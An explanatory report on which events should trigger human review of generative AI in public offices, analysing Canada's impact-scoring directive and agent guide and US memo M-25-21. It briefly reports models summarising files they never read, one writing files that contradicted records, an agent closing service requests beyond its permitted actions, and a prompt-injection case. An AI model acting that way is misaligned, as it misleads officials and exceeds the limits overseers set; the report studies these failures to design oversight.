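# Which events should force human review of generative AI in public administration

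## What a trigger for human review is

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a written request. Public offices use it to draft letters, summarise case files and answer questions from the public, and a few have begun to let it carry out tasks in their computer systems. It makes mistakes that are hard to spot, so officials have to check some of what it produces. Checking everything would use up much of the time the software saves, so each office has to choose what to check.

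A trigger is an event or condition that requires an office to have a person review an AI output or action. In a human review, an official examines the output or action and has the information, time and authority to change or reject it. A check does not count as human review if the official can only click "approve" or never sees the file a letter is based on.

The choice of trigger matters as much as the quality of the reviewers, because even an excellent reviewer cannot correct a letter they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services can gain assurance about AI, makes this point after an experiment on routing outputs to people. The experiment covered one task and one model and did not test the reviewers, so it supports studying triggers but does not show how much good triggers would help.

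### What the software does in an office

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Commission's research service, is based on interviews with 31 people across eight administrations. Norway's welfare agency is piloting tools that draft letters and summarise regulations for caseworkers. Italy's social security institute has put virtual assistants on its public website. Commission departments are trying generative AI for drafting, translation and legal summaries.

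A trigger cannot force review of generative AI use that the agency doesn't see, such as a letter that an official drafted in a private account. Mikalef and colleagues report that public servants often use these tools without formal approval, and they cite a survey from early 2024 in which 30% of public managers already used ChatGPT or something similar at work.

In New Zealand, a government survey on Digital.govt.nz counted 167 AI uses in operation across agencies, not all of them generative, which was three times more than in the earlier survey. Yet 67% of public servants had never tried AI for work, according to a 2025 census cited in *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the Ministry for Regulation's guide for regulators.

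An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems as well as producing text. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as querying databases, running code and sending messages, often with little human involvement. There are still few examples in government. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Estonia's Bürokratt, a chatbot that the state is rebuilding to fetch information from public databases by itself. The paper argues that agents change oversight because someone has to watch them while they run, whereas an official can judge a letter after it is finished.

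### How its errors look

The best-known error is the hallucination, a statement that sounds plausible but has no basis. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues use this example to show what happens when a city skips testing on its own subject matter.

Generative AI can also put false information into records about individuals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the British charity CARE, covers Ada Lovelace Institute research on AI tools that 85 local authorities use to transcribe social workers' conversations. The briefing mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The institute does not oppose the tools. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) thinks they could give social workers considerably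 more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

Omissions are harder to detect than inventions. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, observe that a text can mislead as a whole, even if every sentence in it is true, by leaving out relevant evidence or giving some of it too much weight. For example, a summary of a disability claim could list each medical appointment correctly but leave out the one letter in which a doctor explains that the claimant cannot stand for ten minutes. A reviewer could look up an invented appointment, but nothing in the summary would show that the letter was missing, so only someone who opened the file would notice.

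Sometimes the software has not opened the file either. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten language models on folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's ward plans. When asked to write a short summary of the files, the models produced something in 86% of runs but read the records beyond the introductory files in only half of the runs. Most of the ten models were small or already old by late 2026, so those rates are probably a poor guide to what an office would buy now.

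A more capable model in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed differently. When it was told to look at the files and see what needed doing, it worked on a real open problem in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The weaker models mostly did nothing when given that instruction, which was safer in one respect, because a model that does more of the work has more chances to make mistakes.

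### Four places for a trigger

An office can attach a trigger to a whole system, a single case, a single action, or a request from the person concerned.

An office sets a **system-level trigger** once, by classifying a whole system or use before it runs. A welfare office might decide that an official must review every letter refusing a benefit, whatever the letter contains. The Ministry for Regulation takes this approach, writing that human involvement matters most "at points of consequence", such as licensing and enforcement, and treating checks for missing documents in an application as lower-risk work. Such a rule is easy to explain and hard to evade, but it is blunt because it treats routine and unusual refusals the same way.

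A **case-level trigger** fires on one output or file because of something about it. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system assessing welfare eligibility should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will hand over such cases automatically, since even software that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody built a mechanism for stopping it.

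Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and did not use generative AI, used almost the same signal for the opposite purpose. It compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The scheme treated a mismatch between two records as a finding, when it should have been a reason for a person to review the case.

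Flagging at scale is feasible. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a tool called Whitemail that, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, scans thousands of incoming letters to flag particular people. A case-level trigger would sort the AI's output rather than incoming post, but the technical task is similar.

An **action-level trigger** fires before an agent takes a particular kind of step, such as sending or deleting. An agent in a benefits office could gather payslips and fill in a change of payment, but would have to stop until an official approved the submission. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, describes checkpoints like this, which designers set in advance for named actions. It also describes reviews that the supervising software starts during a run because of unusual behaviour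 or mounting cost. These are more like case-level triggers, since they depend on how the particular run is going. The paper warns that very frequent approval requests can make the reviews worse.

A **request trigger** forces human review when the affected person asks for it. For example, a claimant whose housing support has been cut rings the office and asks for an official to look again. The Ministry for Regulation wants regulators to offer an appeal to a human wherever AI has influenced an outcome. This trigger can catch errors that the other triggers cannot, because the claimant knows things that are not in the file. But she has to realise that something is wrong, know that she can ask, and have the energy to do it, so the trigger gives the least protection to people who find it hardest to complain.

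One letter can fall under several of these triggers. A refusal that an official must review under a system-level rule may also contain an income mismatch, and the claimant may still appeal after reading it.

### Five grounds, and how they conflict

Behind any trigger lies a reason for thinking that a person should look. The rules and proposals of different governments mostly draw on five.

Stakes are what someone could lose if the output is wrong. Affected rights are a separate ground, because a decision can involve a small sum and still affect a legal entitlement or a person's right to a hearing. Uncertainty is the office's or the software's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong. Novelty is how much a case differs from those on which the system was built or tested. Irreversibility means that the office cannot undo the result, as when it has disclosed someone's address to a violent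 former partner.

Stakes, rights and irreversibility concern the consequences of a mistake. An office usually knows these from the type of letter or action before any software runs, so they suit system-level and action-level triggers. Uncertainty and novelty affect how likely a mistake is. That likelihood varies from case to case, so they call for case-level triggers.

A case can meet one ground for review but not another. Suppose a model classifies a woman with two part-time jobs as earning too much for a benefit of €500 a month, with a reported confidence of 98%. In the next file, it has to choose which of two leaflets to enclose, and its reported confidence is only 60%. If uncertainty is the only trigger, an official reviews the choice of leaflet, but the woman's benefit stops without review.

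Multiplying the chance of error by its cost gives the benefit decision a much higher priority for review than the leaflet, as it should. The expected cost is 2% of €500, or €10 for each month without the benefit, against 40% of perhaps €1 for posting the right leaflet. But the calculation works only if the model is right in 98% of the cases where it reports 98% confidence. If one of the jobs ended in March and the file holds nothing later than February, the model can be very confident and wrong, and a reviewer could not tell from the confidence figure that records are missing. The calculation also leaves out rights. If the law entitles the woman to a human decision, she is entitled to one however confident the model is.

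Uncertainty is still a useful ground for review, but it works much better for ordering cases within a class than for deciding which classes matter. When an official faces a thousand refusals with the same stakes, uncertainty may be the only basis for choosing which to review first.

### Before or after, deciding or watching

A trigger must also specify when review happens. Review before an output takes effect can prevent harm, and the EDPS considers this the stage where oversight can matter most. Later review can correct a record, compensate someone, or reveal that the same error appears in hundreds of letters. Bandara and colleagues note that checks after the event provide accountability without prevention, which is a serious weakness when nobody can reverse the action. A late check on a draft policy summary does little harm, but a month's delay in reviewing a stopped payment may cause someone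 to miss a month's rent.

The reviewer's role matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions in aviation, where a person watches an automatic system and steps in to prevent harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person authorises an action before it happens. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also separates these roles, with controls for people who use a system's recommendations and further controls for operators who supervise a system and can halt it. For high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing funds, it calls for more than one person to check independently.

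If an official has to decide each case, no letter goes out until they act, so an overworked office keeps claimants waiting. If the official only monitors, letters go out unless they intervene, so an overworked office sends letters nobody has checked. The phrase "a human oversees the process" describes both arrangements. Even an official who has to decide may approve without examining anything (rubber-stamping) or defer to the machine against the evidence (automation bias).

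### An invented welfare office

An invented example helps to compare triggers numerically. A welfare office uses a model to draft 10,000 letters a month, and 300 of them contain a serious error, meaning one that changes what a claimant receives or has to do. An official takes 10 minutes to review a letter properly, with the file open.

Reviewing every letter would take 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours, a month. If an official works 150 hours a month, that is full-time work for 11 people. They would read roughly 32 sound letters for each one with a serious error.

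Suppose the office can spare only a tenth of that time, so it reviews 1,000 letters picked at random, which takes about 167 hours. Its escalation rate, the share of outputs that go to a reviewer, is then 10%. On average, officials review 30 of the faulty letters, and the other 270 go out to claimants unread. A trigger that sends 1,000 letters to review is better than random selection only if more than 30 of them are faulty.

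## Canada: an impact score and a rule for agents

Canada's federal government relies mainly on a system-level trigger. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it fills in a questionnaire about the software, and the score determines whether a human must make the final decision in every case. If the invented welfare office were a Canadian department, one score would apply to all 10,000 letters. In 2026 the government issued a separate guide that added an action-level trigger for agents.

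The score gets its authority from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, and the Secretariat is its staff.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. Administrative decisions affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a permit or a benefit. About 97 institutions have to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency does not have to, because of the law that established it.

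The directive covers a system even if an official makes the final decision. The government counts a summary as partial automation if the official sees it while deciding. The directive therefore applies to a model that summarises an applicant's information for an official judging eligibility, but not to one that summarises a news article for colleagues. It also covers pilots if their outputs contribute to decisions about real people. It doesn't cover software that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because that software doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

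The boundary is less clear for letters. The government lists document drafting among the activities that fall outside the directive because they don't affect anyone's rights. A model that puts an official's finished decision into plain language may fit that description. But if a model drafts the reasons for a refusal before the official has decided, the draft could shape the decision. A department that treated this as drafting would not score the system, so the requirement for a human decision would never apply.

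### Four levels and one line

The questionnaire gives each system a percentage of the maximum risk score, which places it at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects on people | Final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must decide |
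| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must decide |

The last column comes from Appendix C of the directive. In the 2023 text, Levels III and IV also require specific points in the process where people intervene. That wording specifies who decides but not what that person must examine, so an official who clicked "approve" on every file could arguably satisfy it.

The review that led to the June 2025 version of the directive proposed a stronger requirement. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) keeps the dividing line between Levels II and III, but from Level III up it also requires people to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and allows them to override the system. This is much closer to full human review. For Levels I and II, the draft gives people a role in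 quality assurance and the power to override, but doesn't require them to look at any particular case.

Under the 2023 text, a Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. A department therefore has two reasons to prefer a score of 50% to one of 51%. The lower score avoids the higher approval and saves the staff time that human decisions take.

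From Level II up, a department must explain a refusal to the person concerned and, where appropriate, tell them how to challenge it. The explanation makes review on request more useful, because people can hardly contest reasons they have never seen. The rule does not require anyone to review the refusal before it goes out.

### How a department scores its system

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth at most 169 points. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, carry up to 55 points. Questions about impact carry up to 52 and cover areas such as health, money, rights, and whether the effects of a decision are reversible. The rest concern the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

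Under these weights, a system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other areas before a human had to make the decision. A system with such serious effects would probably get those points, since it is likely to use sensitive records and serve vulnerable people. But the score is a poor measure of stakes alone, because it also counts how the department built the software and where it got the data.

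Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about what the department has done to reduce the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including audit trails and appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which means at least 62, takes 15% off its risk score.

Suppose a benefits system has a risk score of 92, which is 54% of 169, or Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 92 and an official must make every final decision. With 62, the score falls to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, which is 46%, or Level II, and the system can decide without direct human involvement. One mitigation point can make the same difference for any system with a risk score from about 86 to 100.

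Some deduction is reasonable, because a system with good data and a working appeal process is less dangerous than one without them, and the reward may persuade departments to do the work. But many of the precautions are poor substitutes for a human decision. Consulting lawyers and protecting personal data do little for a claimant whom the software wrongly refuses, though an appeal could help if the claimant uses it. If mitigation reduced only the paperwork, and the risk score alone determined who makes the final decision, departments would keep most of the incentive and precautions would not replace human decisions.

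The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm, but not for the risk questions, where it treats an unknown risk as a low one. In the example, unknown answers worth seven points would lower the score from 92 to 85, which is 50% and therefore Level II, without any deduction.

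A department that buys a language model may not know, for instance, how well it works for applicants with different backgrounds. Not knowing this is a reason for more review, yet it can lower the score. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, so they should be able to fill many of the gaps the second time. They cannot fill gaps that depend on information the supplier will not give or on tests nobody has run.

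### What departments require for AI summaries

Published assessments show that departments sometimes require more human involvement than their systems' impact levels require. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes an assistant for a backlog of federal employees' pay cases. The assistant compares an employee's records with the pay rules and writes a summary with advice for a compensation agent, who is a human employee. For example, it may point out that a salary does not match the collective agreement. The department reports that the assistant cut handling time for one type of case by 22% on average.

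The assistant is at Level II, with a risk score of 54, reduced to 46 for mitigation. Public Services and Procurement Canada used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with a maximum of 126 points, so these scores are 43% and 37%. The deduction did not change the level. In the department's first version of the assessment, the mitigation score was 37, just above the 36.8 threshold for the deduction.

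Level II would let the assistant decide cases alone, but the department has chosen to have compensation agents make every decision. The agents can see the steps behind each recommendation and correct errors. If the department wanted the software to decide, it would have to update the assessment, but the directive would not require a person to make the final decision as long as the new score stayed at Level II.

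A second pay tool, described in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), answers questions about pay policy with summaries that link to the original documents. These links make it quicker to check a claim, but they do not show what a summary leaves out.

Omissions matter more in disability claims. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises veterans' applications, again with links to the source documents. The department explains in its answers to common questions that an official can approve an application based on the summary, without a full manual review of the documents. Otherwise, the official must read the entire file before deciding.

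This is a sensible case-level trigger because it directs reading time to the cases where a missing document would most harm the veteran. The rule is weaker against errors in the applicant's favour, such as an invented diagnosis that leads to an approval. The department says it compared decisions made with and without the tool and found the summaries accurate, but its public explanation gives no error rates.

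Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which handles employers' applications to hire foreign workers, has a stricter rule. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) describes an AI-generated report that combines an employer's address, the wage offered and any compliance problems. Officers must still examine all the relevant information independently before they decide. In principle, this protects against wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. But it also reduces the time the report saves, and an officer short of time may read only the report.

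### Who checks the score

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about it, which gives it a lot of discretion. For the pay assistant, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered that the decisions would have "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, which scored one point. It explained that the tool could save money and help resolve more cases. It chose "moderate impact" for health and well-being, but its explanation was about the compensation agents' job satisfaction. Neither explanation mentions employees whose pay the department gets wrong.

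The department says elsewhere in the assessment that staff can amend an incorrect transaction, which is a fair reason for a lower score. A couple of extra points would not have changed the impact level. But for a system closer to the threshold for another level, similar answers could determine whether a human has to be involved.

The problem is worse at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Automate Candidate Evaluations* gave 28 points to a proposed pilot for scoring job candidates, placing the pilot at Level I. Candidates could ask for another selection procedure or challenge their results, so the low score may be justified. But the directive requires peer review by outside experts only at Level II and above, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I also avoids the check most likely to reveal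 the mistake.

Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of parliament in testimony published by openparliament.ca that people applying the directive looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. Without an agreed standard, two departments could in good faith give different answers about similar systems.

The scoring has also changed repeatedly, as the World Privacy Forum (2024) pointed out, and the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. The pay assistant's 54 points were 43% of the old maximum but would be 32% of the current one. The questions have changed too, so the assistant might well score more points now. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version each department used.

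AIGS Canada, an AI governance and safety group, calls for a much larger change in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It wants continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. It compares these safeguards with those in aviation and nuclear power. Such safeguards would be excessive for a tool that looks up union dues, but they are easier to justify for a system that decides whether someone can enter the country.

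The government has answered some of these concerns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication, that departments send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an overview each year. The 2026 instructions for the questionnaire include the approval requirement, as well as the 15% deduction and the rule for unknown answers.

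Approval by a senior official makes someone answerable for the score, but that official is normally responsible for the programme that will use the system. Peer review is more independent. In its peer review guide, the Government of Canada (2025) asks reviewers to examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system.

The most promising proposal was to make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and act on what they find. Departments could use these records to check whether they had scored a system correctly. If officials kept changing the outputs of a Level II system, the department would have good reason to think it had scored the system too low. But officials can override only the outputs they look at, and Level II does not require anyone to look at individual cases, so complaints may be the only evidence of trouble with these systems.

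### Confirmation before an agent acts

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends human review of individual actions. When an agent would change a system's state, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records, the department should have a person review or confirm the action. The department can omit this step only if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible".

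Both conditions have to hold. Adding an internal tag to a file would probably qualify, since an official can remove it in seconds and nobody outside the office is affected. An email to a claimant would not, because the office cannot unsend it. A change to someone's pay rate is less clear, because whether it is reversible can depend on how soon somebody notices it. An official could easily restore the old figure the same day, but after the next pay run the office would have to recover money or pay arrears.

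The rule for agents can call for human confirmation where the impact score does not. Suppose a Level II system awards small grants. The directive allows it to decide alone, but if an agent enters the approval and pays out the money, the guide calls for a person to confirm. Unlike the directive, the guide is advice and not mandatory. Singapore and Australia have also adopted human approval before risky agent actions.

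The guide also recommends limiting what an agent can do. Agents should have read-only access by default, and a department should grant permission to edit or send only for the step that needs it. A log that the agent cannot alter should record its actions, and staff should be able to stop the agent from outside.

One of the guide's case studies shows why a department might need all of this. An agent is designed only to sort service requests and draft replies. During a surge in demand, it begins to close requests after drafting replies, because certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. Some people receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

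In the guide's better version of the story, the agent may take only a short list of actions and is not allowed to send final replies or change a request's status. If it triggers a closure anyway, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a stop button and have already tested how to reopen a request. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers closures, but the team notices at once and reopens the affected cases.

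The agent could close a request without permission to do so, because an action it was allowed to take had the same effect. A trigger tied only to the "close" command would have missed this. The department has to monitor changes in the request's status, whatever command causes them. The case study does not name a department and reads as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens or how well the safeguards work.

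In a second case study, an agent reads documents containing hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The team pauses the run because of unusual behaviour and reviews it before the agent can share anything. A list of risky actions might not be enough here, since an agent following someone else's instructions can misuse normally harmless permissions.

### Borderline files and tired reviewers

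The Government of Canada's guide also describes a trigger for reviewing individual cases. It lists escalating "ambiguous or borderline files" to human decision makers for immediate and full review as a useful task for an agent, but it does not define "borderline" or set a threshold. A department that adopts the idea has to define the term itself, and it should not rely on the agent's judgement alone. A model classified the woman with two part-time jobs with 98% confidence, so it would not have flagged her case as borderline.

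Every confirmation and escalation takes an official's time. The guide therefore calls for a plan that sets out how much oversight an agent will need and how the department will resource it. The plan should address reviewer fatigue and explain how oversight will remain effective as the use of agents grows.

The invented welfare office shows why the plan needs numbers. It could spare about 167 hours a month for review. If its agent took 10,000 actions a month that changed a record or sent a message, officials would have about one minute to review each. That may be enough to confirm that a letter is going to the right address, but checking the reasons for a refusal against the file takes ten minutes. Exempting trivial actions would leave more time for the others.

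The guide also warns that officials under pressure may begin to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. It suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which could reveal a decline in the agent's work or the officials' skills. It sets no daily limit on confirmations per official, so each department has to work out how many one person can handle.

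## United States: a list of high-impact uses

US federal agencies decide whether a use of AI meets a definition of "high-impact" instead of scoring their AI systems. They start from a list of uses that they must presume to be high-impact. Like Canada's impact level, the label is a system-level trigger, because an agency applies it once to a whole use. But a US agency can sometimes avoid the label by showing that an official really makes the decision, whereas the Canadian directive covers a system even when an official decides.

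The rules come from Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. The memo replaced a 2024 Biden administration version and covers generative AI and older kinds of machine learning, but not national security systems.

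### The definition and the list

A use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These effects include those on civil rights, privacy, health, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. A use is not high-impact if the AI's output plays only a minor part in the decision, however serious the decision's effects.

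Vought lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Several concern physical dangers, such as robots and hazardous chemicals. These matter most to ordinary administration:

- applying for or deciding on critical benefits and services, including loans and public housing, and checking whether people remain eligible
- detecting fraud in government services and deciding penalties connected with benefits
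- preparing or deciding risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay, including for asylum, detention and travel approval
- screening, hiring, paying, promoting, disciplining or dismissing federal employees
- translating, when the answers are legally binding or the conversation directly informs a decision

The wording leaves gaps. For example, a model that summarises an asylum file does not obviously prepare a "risk assessment", so an agency might argue that the presumption does not apply. The agency would still have to check whether the summary meets the general definition.

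An official can rebut the presumption by notifying the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. Every agency must have this officer, who can reverse the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency does not need outside approval, but it must publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as the law allows.

The rebuttal would be easy to accept if the hypothetical welfare office used a model only to put an official's finished decision into plain language, because the model's output would not be a basis for the decision. It would be much harder to defend if the model had recommended the refusal.

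### What the label requires

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. Three further requirements directly concern human review.

Agencies must provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but the memo does not define "suitable". They must also have a fail-safe that limits significant harm, where practicable. Vought's example of an exception is a safety mechanism that must act immediately and cannot wait for a person's approval. Few administrative letters are that urgent, and an office could usually hold a refusal until an official releases it.

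People affected by AI-enabled decisions must also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". This is a request trigger, which agencies can handle through their existing appeal processes. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that the 2024 version required agencies to notify people negatively affected by AI and to let people opt out. The current memo dropped both requirements. A claimant can still appeal a refusal, but if she doesn't know that software summarised her file, she has less reason to suspect that the summary left out a document.

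None of this is a case-level trigger. Agencies do not have to send a file to an official because two records conflict, the model is uncertain or the case is unusual. The memo calls for periodic human review as part of monitoring, but this review is meant to find problems with the system as a whole. One benefits agency could review every refusal and another only those that claimants appeal, and both could call their oversight suitable. The invented welfare office could also call it suitable to review a random tenth of its letters, although most serious errors would still reach claimants.

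Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. Some exemption makes sense, because an agency cannot learn how a tool performs in real work without trying it. But the memo sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, and a pilot with 300 claimants can stop benefits for any of them.

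The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that following them would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must renew it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by the April deadline. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

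### When AI is "a principal basis"

An agency that wants to avoid all these practices can argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Vought allows for this in a footnote, even for uses in the presumed categories. This is reasonable for software that finds a claimant's payslips for an official to read, but not for software that recommends a refusal the official merely confirms. Summaries are the difficult case because the official makes the decision, but the software selects much of what the official sees.

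A use can be labelled high-impact even if an official is involved, since Vought writes that the determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". Just Security reported that under the earlier rules, the Department of Homeland Security labelled some uses as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output, although the information could feed into an investigation or prosecution.

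The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, issued its own guidance in August 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo by its director, Scott Kupor (2026), advises agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the work. The office consulted OMB, but its views are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two memos conflict.

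Kupor applies the test to common hiring tasks:

| Task for the AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a job announcement | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screen and summarise résumés | An official reviews the whole application and decides on that basis | Officials approve the output without reviewing the application |
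| Recommend applicants to reject | An official checks the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion | The official's recorded reasons only repeat the AI's |
| Score candidates | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's answers | The official cannot review how the AI reached the score |

The two memos are consistent as written. Kupor describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal" and does not treat oversight as an exemption in itself. If an official approves whatever the software produces, the output is still a principal basis for the decision and the use is high-impact. European data protection law raises a similar problem with its test of whether a decision is "solely" automated.

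In practice, Kupor's reading is more lenient than it looks. Vought's definition refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision could have two. An official who reads an AI summary and then goes through the application may have relied heavily on both. But Kupor asks what justified the decision, and if the official's own review did, the summary generally doesn't count as a principal basis.

The test is also weak when a summary omits something. Kupor wants officials to justify their decisions from the source documents, so that they would reach the same result from those documents alone. If a summary leaves out the year in which an applicant supervised a team, an official who reads it first may skim past that year in the application, sincerely conclude that the applicant lacks experience, and cite the right pages. The file would then look like independent judgement, and nobody could tell from it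 what the official would have decided without the summary.

A bigger difficulty is that an agency classifies a use by describing how officials will review its outputs, but whether they do so depends on thousands of later decisions. If the Chief AI Officer accepts the description, the agency no longer has to carry out the testing, training and monitoring that could show the description was wrong. Kupor partly addresses this for hiring. He says that agencies should use sampling to check the accuracy of screening tools, keep each hiring action auditable, and revisit a determination if audits show that the review is not working as documented. But he does not say how often to audit or what result would count as failure.

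If human review turns out to be nominal, the agency must treat the use as high-impact and then adopt the minimum practices, obtain a waiver or stop the use. Affected people cannot enforce these requirements because neither memo creates rights for the public. They would have to rely on other law or an existing appeal process.

Staffing figures offer a simple check on an agency's claim of human review. If the invented welfare office said that officials independently reviewed every letter, but it had only a tenth of the staff hours needed, an auditor could reject the claim without reading any letters. Having enough hours would not prove that the reviews were good.

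Reaction to the hiring memo was mixed. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), from the federal technology trade publication FedScoop, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that AI could assess, summarise and recommend candidates without the minimum safeguards, even though this would probably strongly influence who got the job. Adam Starr, the personnel office's chief information officer, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

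Starr is right about a tool that drafts a job announcement. For tools that assess applicants, Anex-Ries has the better argument, because an agency can still use a high-impact tool as long as it tests and monitors it. That seems a modest burden when someone's job is at stake. The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* used a broader definition. Friedler and Selbst note that it covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. That would include most résumé summaries, but also many tools that need little supervision.

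### What agencies did with the label

Agencies publish their uses of AI in annual inventories. The 2025 inventories list over 3,600 uses, up from about 2,133 the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Part of the increase comes from broader reporting. OMB lets agencies report common uses, including writing first drafts and summarizing long reports, collectively unless they are high-impact. The inventories can therefore show that an agency drafts documents with AI, but often not which documents or who checks them.

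The share of AI uses labeled high-impact varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* gives 59% for Veterans Affairs, 36% for Justice and 23% for Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services had two high-impact uses out of nearly 450. Differences in the agencies' work are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the definition of high-impact includes effects on health and safety.

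One of the health department's exclusions shows how much can depend on "principal basis". Its refugee office uses an AI agent to extract information about the parents of children separated from their families, and to check whether border officials sent everything they should have. The department labelled this use safety-impacting in 2024, but now says that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for any decision. But if the tool wrongly marks a record as complete, staff may never ask for the missing information, even if no single data point is a principal basis for a decision.

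The department also plans to use generative AI for the first scoring of health scholarship essays. It did not list this use as presumed high-impact. The tool was not yet in operation, and staff may intend to read every essay, but a first score could easily affect which applicants they take seriously.

The April 2026 deadline prompted some agencies to act. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had completed the risk management entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or returned them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Homeland Security, Justice and several other departments had not published updates.

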